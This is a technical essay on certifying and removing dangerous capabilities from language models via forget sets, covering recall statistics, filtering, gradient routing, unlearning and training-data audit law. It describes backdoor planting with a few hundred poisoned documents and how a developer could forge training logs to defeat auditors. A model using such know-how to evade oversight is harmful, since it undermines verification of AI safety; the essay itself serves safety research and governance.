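Suppose a developer has found 50,000 documents about a dangerous technique and discarded 100 million others. An expert reads a random 3,000 of the discarded documents and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of them were relevant, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence:

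p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001

So up to 0.1 per cent of the discarded documents, or about 100,000, could be relevant. The developer can claim only that recall is at least 50,000/150,000, or about 33 per cent.

To claim 95 per cent recall, the developer would have to show that the search missed no more than about 2,630 documents. That requires checking a sample of roughly 114,000 documents and finding none that the search missed.

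| Documents sampled, none relevant | Most the search could have missed | Lowest possible recall (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 99,800 | 33 |
| 30,000 | 9,990 | 83 |
| 114,000 | 2,630 | 95 |
| 593,000 | 505 | 99 |

An expert reading one document per minute would need about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to read 114,000 documents. This helps explain why O'Brien and colleagues never measured their filter's accuracy on the corpus itself.

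Even a very good search would usually fail the test. If true recall were 97 per cent, the discarded documents would include about 1,550 relevant ones, and a sample of 114,000 would have only a 17 per cent chance of containing none of them. A test that allows one hit needs a sample of about 180,000.

Smaller samples are more useful in lawsuits because the collections are smaller. In an example from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, a sample of 1,078 from about 100,000 discarded documents contains three relevant ones. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* therefore puts recall between 83 and 99 per cent.

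The calculation for the forget set also assumes that all 50,000 documents found are relevant. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a precision of 44 per cent on labelled documents. If only that share of the 50,000 were relevant, the clean sample of 3,000 would guarantee a recall of only 18 per cent. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents reviewers accepted as well as those they discarded, because an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall.

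### When to stop

A searcher who fails an elusion test will normally search further and test again, which makes a later clean result less trustworthy. Suppose so many relevant documents remain that a sample has only a 5 per cent chance of being clean. If the searcher tests ten times and the extra searching finds almost nothing, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one sample will be clean. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that reviews which stop at the first good result tend to stop on a sample that makes the search look more complete than it is.

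Their own rule fixes the stopping point in advance. Before the review starts, someone labels random documents until the sample contains a set number of relevant ones. The main reviewers aren't told which documents these are, and they stop once they have found a preset number of them. If the sample contains 14 relevant documents, a review with less than 80 per cent recall has at most a 4.4 per cent chance (0.8¹⁴) of having found them all. Finding all 14 therefore supports a claim of at least 80 per cent recall with 95 per cent confidence. With 50 relevant documents in the sample, the reviewers need to find 45 to support the same claim.

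The larger sample takes more work to assemble but can let the review stop much sooner. In one of Lewis and colleagues' simulations, the most expensive of 100 reviews cost 14 times as much with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. A rule that requires reviewers to find every sampled document is also vulnerable to a single labelling error. If they reject one of the 14 by mistake, they may search the rest of the collection for a document they have already read.

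For 95 per cent recall, the sample would need at least 59 relevant documents, and the reviewers would have to find them all. If about one document in 2,000 is relevant, as in the forget-set example, they would have to read about 118,000 documents to assemble that sample. The rule removes the bias from repeated testing, but it requires as much reading as the large elusion test.

Rules that take less work rely on patterns in the review, such as a fall in the number of relevant documents per batch. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) presents a model-based rule that estimates how many relevant documents exist and stops the review when reviewers seem to have found enough. The rule had the smallest average error of those compared, but it offers no guarantee if the model is wrong.

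### Better samples and second searches

Stratified sampling divides the discarded documents into groups and samples some groups more heavily. Suppose a classifier picks out the 1 million discarded documents most similar to the ones already found. If the search missed 2,000 relevant documents and 1,800 of them are in this group, a random sample of 3,000 documents from the whole pile would contain 0.06 relevant documents on average. A sample of the same size from the group would contain 5.4 on average, so the developer would almost certainly learn that the search was incomplete.

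A clean sample from the smaller group is harder to interpret. It would show that the group contains at most about 1,000 relevant documents, so recall would be at least 98 per cent if the other 99 million documents contained none. But the classifier put those documents in the larger group because they don't resemble the known relevant ones, and a relevant Persian article, forum thread in everyday words or script for a laboratory robot may not resemble them either. A developer who isn't willing to assume that the larger group is clean has to sample it almost as heavily as before.

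In *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Li and Kanoulas (2020) adapt the chance of sampling each document as the review proceeds, then estimate how many relevant documents remain. The standard correction for unequal sampling weights each relevant document by one divided by its chance of selection, so a document with a one in ten chance counts as ten and one with a one in 100,000 chance counts as 100,000. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far too low until the sample includes one of the relevant documents that were unlikely to be selected.

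Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. Suppose a keyword search finds 40,000 relevant documents and a separate search finds 30,000, with 24,000 in common. The second search found 60 per cent of the first search's documents. If it also found 60 per cent of all relevant documents, the total is

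N ≈ (40,000 × 30,000) / 24,000 = 50,000

Together, the searches found 46,000 different documents, so the estimated recall is 92 per cent.

This assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a document found by one is no more likely to be found by the other. Suppose another 50,000 relevant documents are in languages that neither search covers. The counts and the 92 per cent estimate stay the same, but true recall is 46 per cent. Two English keyword lists would share this weakness. A keyword search and an influence ranking would probably be a better pair, because they tend to miss documents for different reasons. Chao's estimator, a related method, allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but it gives only a minimum for the number missed.

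### Reviewers make mistakes

All these methods depend on someone recognising a relevant document. Language models could make reading 114,000 documents affordable. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's decisions with those of human reviewers and reports 89 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision.

A later case study by the law firm Redgrave compared a language model with human reviewers working with an older kind of classifier, using 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. The model found 87.7 per cent of the relevant documents and the human review found 64.4 per cent, but *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that the two figures aren't comparable. The human review counted a document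 as found only if both the classifier and a reviewer selected it, whereas nobody checked the language model's selections. Recall was 97.2 per cent for the older classifier without the human check, and 59.5 per cent for the language model with it. A classifier trained on only 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions did about as well as the language model.

The human reviewers had rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those the reviewers accepted. Cormack and Grossman therefore stress that recall always depends on who judges relevance. Experts can also disagree with themselves. Cormack and Grossman cite an archivist who labelled the same documents twice. The documents he marked relevant both times made up only 60 to 81 per cent of those he marked relevant at least once.

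Such errors weaken an elusion test. If a reviewer recognises only 66 per cent of relevant documents, finding none in a sample of 3,000 allows for about 151,000 missed documents instead of 100,000, and the guaranteed recall falls from 33 to 25 per cent. Even this correction assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the search. If a developer uses the same language model to build the forget set and to check the discarded documents, the model may miss the same documents both times, and the sample will appear to contain no relevant documents.

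### Relevant documents and responsible ones

In a lawsuit, a lawyer can usually judge whether a document is relevant by reading it, but nobody can tell by reading a document how much it contributed to a model's skill. For one of the facts Chang and colleagues studied, the highest-ranked passage was about a namesake, and an expert checking a sample would have marked it irrelevant. An elusion test therefore estimates recall for documents about a subject, which may differ from recall for the documents that taught the skill.

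Replacing the expert's judgement with a causal test wouldn't solve this. Retraining without each of 3,000 sampled documents in turn would take far too much compute, and it could miss responsible documents that others can replace, as in the corpus where any three of ten documents were enough.

Recall also gives every document equal weight. If the search missed the only clear account of a difficult laboratory step, recall would barely change, and a random sample of 3,000 from the 100 million discarded documents would have about a one in 33,000 chance of including that account. Other missed documents can matter very little, as Shan and colleagues found with planted photographs.

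A recall that would satisfy a court could still be too low for a forget set. At 95 per cent, the search in the example could have missed about 2,600 documents, roughly ten times the 250 that were enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models. A court can excuse a missed document if finding it would have cost too much, but the model still trains on it.

### What a recall certificate could state

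A developer with a clean sample of 114,000 documents could honestly certify something like "With 95 per cent confidence, the forget set contains at least 95 per cent of the documents in this version of the corpus that meet the attached definition, and at most 2,630 such documents remain outside it."

The definition would have to be specific enough for another reviewer to apply, with examples of borderline cases. The certificate should describe how the developer drew the sample and report every earlier test, including the failed ones. It should give the reviewers' error rate, which the developer could measure by hiding known relevant documents in the sample, and the developer should adjust the recall figure for that rate. If the estimate came from stratified sampling or capture-recapture, the certificate should state the assumptions behind it. It should also list any training material that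 the developer didn't sample, such as images or reinforcement learning tasks.

Even with this, the developer could certify only how many documents about the subject the search had found. The developer would have to test a model trained without those documents before claiming that it lacked the skill.

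## Can a capability be removed with an incomplete forget set?

A developer who can certify only 95 per cent recall may not need to find the remaining documents. A search succeeds if the documents it misses are too few to teach the skill, which may explain why O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter lowered one test score to chance. An incomplete forget set can also work because some methods treat the listed documents as examples and also remove related knowledge that the model learned from unlisted ones. Both approaches have worked in some experiments and failed in others.

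### Filtering tokens with imperfect labels

Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens of medical text worked far better than filtering whole documents. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, even though the classifier's token choices differed from the reference labels about 11 per cent of the time, and those labels also contained errors.

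To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a, and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When 89 per cent of labels are correct (a = 0.89), flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though the effect levelled off at high error rates.

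A developer with a poor classifier can lower the score at which it flags a token. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 tokens are medical. At a higher threshold, the classifier might flag 50 tokens, 40 of them medical, so recall and precision are both 80 per cent. At a lower threshold, it might flag 300 tokens, 49 of them medical. Recall rises to 98 per cent, but precision falls to 16 per cent, and the model loses 251 harmless tokens in every 1,000.

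Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, in models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, lower thresholds, which remove more tokens, came closer to removing medicine while keeping everything else, although they also made the models worse overall. The proposed explanation is that an aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. But Rathi and Radford note that a model that learns ordinary subjects from so little text might also learn medicine from the few passages that the filter misses.

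Their token classifiers also worked well despite poor training labels. A large classifier trained on the labels of a much smaller one became more accurate than its teacher. The same experiment with whole documents produced a classifier worse than its teacher.

### Reserving part of the network

If the filter misses a document, the model trains on it like any other. Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), is meant to control which part of the network learns from such a document. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

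Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. The whole network predicts text labelled as unwanted, but the software sets the gradients of the unreserved parameters to zero, so only the reserved part learns. For text labelled as harmless, the software switches off the reserved part, so the rest of the network learns to predict the text without it. Unlabelled text, including any documents the search missed, trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

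This can remove knowledge from missed documents because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds features in the reserved part that help predict the subject. When the model trains on an unlabelled document about the same subject, those features already predict much of it, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. In one demonstration, the researchers confined learning about the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity. The words most closely aligned with that dimension afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't singled out.

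Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove the ability to write stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When they hid some of the labels, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering, which means retraining without the labelled stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, especially when they routed more text. With complete labels, filtering made the ability harder to relearn than gradient routing did.

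They also tested a 700-million-parameter model, routing only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "RNA", to the reserved part. They deleted that part, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and then trained it on two examples from the WMDP biology papers. Its loss on other papers from that collection was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 for ordinary web text. With the 20 tokens left out of the calculation, the increase on the papers was still 0.171, so the removal affected more than the listed words.

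Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns from missed text. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model ended up predicting Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio, which they call leakage, is

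965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

For filtering, the ratio is 1 by definition. With SGTM, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But SGTM also weakened the models' English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the final SGTM model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80 per cent of the way through training. Spanish is also easy to target because its vocabulary makes almost every missed passage recognisable.

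The results are less dramatic for more realistic subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave an 800-million-parameter model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they labelled only half the training data, the model without the modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Some of the remaining ability is general skill with language, which no filter would remove, but the model still kept considerable knowledge of the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the method to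 reinforcement learning, where detected examples of bad behaviour update only a removable part of the model.

### Widening the filter

A developer worried about missed documents can also filter more broadly, but the model then learns less about neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues tested this by filtering biology out of English Wikipedia before training a 254-million-parameter model on it. Their weak filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7 per cent of the text. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because these often explain some biology.

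The strict filter removed more biology than the weak one, but it damaged the neighbouring subjects so much that the weak filter offered the better trade-off. SGTM, which used only the biology labels, left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The model's performance on the neighbouring subjects was between the results for the two filters. SGTM also made the model slightly worse at general knowledge, a loss equivalent to about 5 per cent of the training compute.

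The SGTM model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU took 50. But the SGTM model was also somewhat weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to make it equally weak, the two relearned at a similar pace in the later stages.

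Filtering tokens reduces the collateral damage. Rathi and Radford's filter lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. But even filtering tokens can't separate knowledge that two subjects share, such as the general biology that Cloud and colleagues think might be enough to help make a weapon.

### When a few missed examples are enough

Other experiments show that a model can keep a behaviour even when the developer finds most of the responsible data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers trained on partly corrupted data. They varied the share of the corrupted data that the developer had identified, from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

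In one test, researchers created a backdoor by adding a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 training images and giving them all the same label, so that the model would give that answer whenever it saw the patch. Retraining without the identified images made no difference when the developer had found less than 80 per cent of the patched images. Even at 80 per cent, the roughly 100 remaining images kept the backdoor working. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and retraining helped steadily more as the identified share of mislabelled images rose.

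One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, was far better than retraining at removing the backdoor. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data, and it succeeded with only 10 per cent of the altered images identified. But it did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs caused by the swapped labels, and in the backdoor test it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights were extremely important for the backdoor, while the effect of the swapped labels was spread more evenly across the network.

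In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the regularity of the corrupted data, meaning how much the examples have in common. Images with the same patch and label are highly regular, so a model can learn the whole pattern from a few and apply it to the rest. Randomly mislabelled images have no shared pattern, so the damage from missing one is limited to that image. Images of cats and dogs with swapped labels fall in between.

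The REM method adds new neurons to the trained model and uses the known corrupted examples to unlearn the corruption from the original part of the model. It then trains the enlarged model on all the data, including undiscovered corrupted examples. Every known corrupted example passes through the same set of new neurons, so the corruption collects there, while every other example passes through a random set of new neurons. Deleting the new neurons should then remove the corruption, including what the model relearned from the undiscovered examples.

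Schoepf and colleagues tested REM with 1,000 corrupted images, at three levels of regularity and with 10 to 100 per cent of the corruption identified. Averaged over these conditions, the model correctly labelled 81 per cent of the corrupted images after REM, compared with 54 per cent after retraining without the identified images and 35 per cent with no correction. Accuracy on clean images was about the same in all three cases. But the models were small image classifiers, and correcting a label is a different task from removing a capability.

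### Unlearning without a forget set

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes RELOAD, an unlearning method that needs no forget set. Its main purpose is to protect privacy, rather than to avoid the search for responsible documents. A company that wants to unlearn someone's records normally has to keep them until the unlearning is finished, and a thief could steal them in the meantime. RELOAD lets the company delete the records at once.

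It does this by storing the gradient of the total loss over the whole training set, calculated at the end of training. If F is the forget set and D the whole training set, then

∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(D∖F)

The company can therefore recover the forget set's gradient from the stored gradient and the data it still has. RELOAD takes one step to raise the loss on the forget set, resets the weights most closely tied to that set, and trains the model further on the remaining data.

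RELOAD removes the need to store the forget set, but the company still has to know which records to delete. If a search misses ten laboratory documents, they stay in D∖F, and the subtraction cancels their gradients.

RELOAD can generalise from a partial list in favourable cases. Newatia and colleagues report that it corrected a backdoor from 100 altered images when they had identified only ten. This may be because the images shared a pattern, so the weights that mattered for those ten also mattered for the rest. On language models, RELOAD worked for forgetting 1 per cent of a set of invented authors. At 5 and 10 per cent, it still made the model forget them but damaged its other abilities.

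### What decides whether a partial list works

Triantafillou and colleagues note that it is still an open question how large a forget set must be relative to all the data that carries the behaviour. They suggest that the answer depends on the method, how representative the known examples are, and how regular the behaviour is.

Whether an incomplete forget set removes a capability depends partly on how many documents teach it and how many of them the model needs. Suppose 20 documents describe a technique and a search misses each with an independent probability of 5 per cent. The chance that at least one stays in the corpus is 64 per cent, but if the model needs at least three, the chance that enough remain is about 8 per cent. A rare fact that a model must see several times may therefore disappear even though the search was incomplete. A general method is harder to remove, because many documents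 show the same pattern and a model can learn it from whichever ones remain.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but real misses tend to cluster, which can make failure far more likely at the same average recall. If the technique requires ten of the 20 documents, independent misses would leave ten or more in the training data less than one time in 10 million. But if all 20 are in Persian and the search has a 5 per cent chance of overlooking Persian documents altogether, enough would remain one time in 20.

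Most of the encouraging experiments don't test for clustered misses. Goel and colleagues assume that the identified examples are a random sample of all the corrupted ones, and Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random. The Wikipedia test and the 20 virology tokens are better evidence, because the missed text differed systematically from the labelled text. Absorption might extend to a Persian article, since models represent meaning partly in a way that is shared across languages, but a laboratory script full of numbers may have too little in common with the labelled papers. *DETER* (2026) studies a training signal that works against learning medical text, but it also doesn't settle how missed subdomains affect the result.

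The evidence on how model size affects filtering seems contradictory. Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents worked on models of every size they tried, so a larger model trained on more data needs a more accurate filter. Yet Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion parameters. These two studies compare filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A larger filtered model could therefore fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still become good enough to be dangerous.

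The tests also differ in what they count as failure. Goel and colleagues tested the exact behaviour that the corrupted images taught, so missing a few images was enough to fail. Most of the filtering and routing studies measured average loss across a whole subject, which would hardly change if a model kept one complete protocol out of hundreds. Shilov and colleagues checked individual tokens and found that the loss had risen broadly rather than on a few extreme ones, but their models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities. A hazardous procedure is narrow, like the backdoor, so results averaged over all of medicine or biology probably make an incomplete forget set look safer than it is.

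## What records would show what a model learned from?

To build a forget set or check someone else's, an investigator needs to know exactly what text the model trained on. A list of crawled websites isn't enough, because developers filter the pages, remove duplicates and cut long documents into pieces before training. A laboratory protocol could be on a listed website but missing from the training text.

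| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact text after filtering, deduplication and tokenisation | Did the model train on this document, or on part of it? |
| Order and repetition | When did the model train on it, and how many times? |
| Mixture weights | How much of the training did each source make up? |
| Checkpoints, optimiser state and random seeds | Can someone repeat part of the run? |
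| Fine-tuning data | Did the skill arrive after pretraining? |
| Teacher models, prompts and outputs | Did another model supply the knowledge? |
| Reinforcement learning tasks, graders and logs | Did the model learn it from its own attempts? |

Order and repetition matter because a model may never learn a fact whose appearances are too far apart. Mixture weights can make a small source important. If a source makes up 1 per cent of the corpus but 5 per cent of training, the model trains on each of its documents about five times as often as on an average one. Some attribution methods also need checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that developers record each checkpoint's weights, the data that produced them, and auxiliary information such as the optimiser's state. For synthetic text, the record must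 also cover the model that wrote it.

### What an open corpus allows

Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with everything the model trained on. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from later stages of training. The tool's index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and displays up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

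In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and one line of its working appeared word for word in the post-training data. The line calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four items from ten. The model might have solved the problem without training on that line, since many textbooks explain the same formula. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it.

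Exact matching can also miss the text that mattered. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo 2's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. About 86 per cent of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1 per cent in its decisions. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

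Still, an open corpus lets outsiders run the keyword searches, influence estimates and retraining ablations described earlier. They can also show that the model didn't train on an exact sentence by searching the whole corpus and finding no match. A company that keeps its corpus private could run the same search for an auditor.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline", with three sections. The first covers the developer, the model and the general types of data. The second lists data sources, such as public datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer respected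 copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Developers must publish a summary for any model released since 2 August 2025, and have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older models.

Few developers had published the required summaries of their training content by January 2026, when Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for them in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found four, for SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Bria 3.2, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded each document on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got an A for transparency, while Phi-4 got a D. No later count appears to exist, so it's unclear how much enforcement has changed this.

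The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that on 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. No fines have been reported so far.

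Developers also have to keep unpublished documentation, a duty listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer selected and filtered them. This is more useful to an investigator than the public summary, but it isn't a list of documents. The AI Office can ask for more detail, but it can't obtain records the developer never kept.

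California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 topics. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), these include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning, and any use of synthetic data. The law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. It covers systems released since 2022. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

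OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. xAI has posted a similarly broad summary and is suing to block the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that decision on 18 November and hadn't published a ruling by 28 November, so the law remains in effect.

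### From sources to documents

Suppose two developers start with the same web crawl. One trains on all of it, while the other first uses O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist to remove 34.5 million documents. Both could truthfully name the same source and collection dates, although their models would perform very differently on questions about dangerous biology. The California law would require the second developer to mention the filtering, but a reader couldn't check what the filter had missed.

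This gap is partly deliberate. The European summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and the Act calls for it to be broad in scope instead of technically detailed. Assembling a forget set requires a record that lists each document's origin, the exact version of its text, and when the model trained on it.

A developer could keep a small record of its training documents by storing a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a text of any length, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. An auditor could use them to check whether the corpus contained an exact copy of a known document. But they wouldn't help find paraphrases or unknown documents about a technique, so searching for the documents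 responsible for a hazardous capability still requires the full text.

### Reasons not to keep the data

Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete the training text. At about four characters per token, 4.6 trillion tokens take up roughly 18 terabytes, and Liu and colleagues ran their search tool with 40 terabytes of disks. Checkpoints take up much more space. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 checkpoints need 2,000 terabytes, and several times more with the optimiser's state. A developer could save fewer checkpoints and recreate the missing ones when needed, but would have to repeat part of the training to do so.

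Privacy and copyright are harder problems. Someone who asks a company to delete their data probably wants it removed from the archive too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can make personal information and copyrighted text in the corpus easier to find. A copyright holder could also use a complete record as evidence in a lawsuit. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

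A developer could delete a private record and keep only its hash. However, anyone with the hash of a phone number could hash possible phone numbers until one matched. To prevent this, the developer would need to add a secret random value to each record before hashing it and reveal that value only to the auditor.

A hazard search creates a security problem because, once a classifier has scored every document for danger, the highest-scoring ones form a reading list for anyone who wants to build a weapon. The models could also help to reveal that list. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) deleted records exactly from small image models and compared each model before and after deletion. Given one deleted record and one retained record, their attack would identify the deleted one 89 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and model. They chose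 models that overfit, so the leak would probably be smaller in a large language model. But a developer that has already released the original model should still consider what a comparison could reveal.

Some training data may already be gone. A duty to publish a summary doesn't require a developer to keep the text, and OpenAI's California summary dates the start of its data collection to around 2018, years before either law. Downloading the same websites again wouldn't restore a lost corpus, because pages change and disappear. A developer could run the old filters on archived copies of the web, and any surviving hashes would show which recovered documents exactly matched the originals. Without hashes, the result would only be a substitute for the original corpus, and nobody could tell how many documents were missing.

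### Why the weights can't settle it

An auditor who receives a corpus has to trust that it's complete unless they can check it against the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the model's weights can't provide that check, because different data can produce the same weights.

Training software usually updates a model with the average gradient of a batch of examples. In a model with one parameter, a batch with gradients 3 and 5 and a batch with gradients 2 and 6 both average 4, so they produce the same update. A dishonest developer could therefore keep the model, edit its training log to replace every batch containing an unwanted document with one that has the same average gradient, and present the altered log as proof of retraining without that document.

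While training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches containing a chosen image with batches that lacked it. With large batches, the resulting weights differed from the originals by only about 0.000001 to 0.00001. The difference stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew the replacements from just 1,000 images, one-sixtieth of the training set. They conclude that neither the weights nor a log of how the weights changed can prove that a developer left out certain data. An auditor can instead check whether the developer followed a procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

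The experiments altered only a sample of training steps, rather than a whole log, and used a tiny network. The researchers also concede that some verification schemes might catch the forgery. Forging a large language model's training log could be much harder, but an auditor can't rely on that without evidence.

Testing the model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any model, someone could build another with identical outputs that still holds all the original's internal features, connected to the output by weights of zero. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the developer supply the evidence. They measure how much less probable the forget set's text becomes after unlearning, and for some methods they train the model to increase that drop. This can show a user that the model now treats the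 listed text differently, but it provides no information about documents missing from the list. In their full system, the original model still drafts the answers.

### Fixing the record before training

A developer can make a record of its training corpus much harder to rewrite by publishing a hash of the whole corpus before training begins. This is a cryptographic commitment, because any later change to the corpus would produce a different hash. But the hash doesn't show that the developer trained on that corpus.

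Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to connect the two, which they call proof of training data. The developer calculates a random seed from the documents d₁ to dₙ:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, ∘ means joining the codes end to end, and r is a random number the developer chooses. The seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one document changes the whole order, so a developer can't later swap in an equivalent batch unnoticed. Choi and colleagues argue that this rules out the known methods of forging a log.

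The auditor then receives the data, code and checkpoints. A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor can measure the loss on a sample of documents at several checkpoints and see whether this advantage peaks where it should according to the log. With a 1 per cent sample, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for the training run. If part of the log looks suspicious, the auditor can repeat that part of the training and compare the results.

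These tests are poor at catching small secret additions, which matter most for a dangerous skill. The auditor can't measure the loss on documents that the developer has hidden. In an experiment with a 124-million-parameter model, repeating one stretch of training revealed undeclared computer code, but the code made up 5 per cent of the stretch, or about 25 million tokens. If the 100 laboratory documents in the earlier example had 1,000 tokens each, they would make up only 0.02 per cent of a stretch that size. The auditor also has to repeat the right stretch. If the documents were all in one of 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeated ten at random, the auditor would have a 1 per cent chance of including it.

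An auditor who already suspects a particular document is in a better position, because the model's loss on that document at each checkpoint may show the same temporary advantage. But similar documents in the corpus could blur that signal, and failing to find it wouldn't prove that the document was absent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a model did not train on certain data as a problem for future research. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts don't yet exist when the developer makes the commitment.

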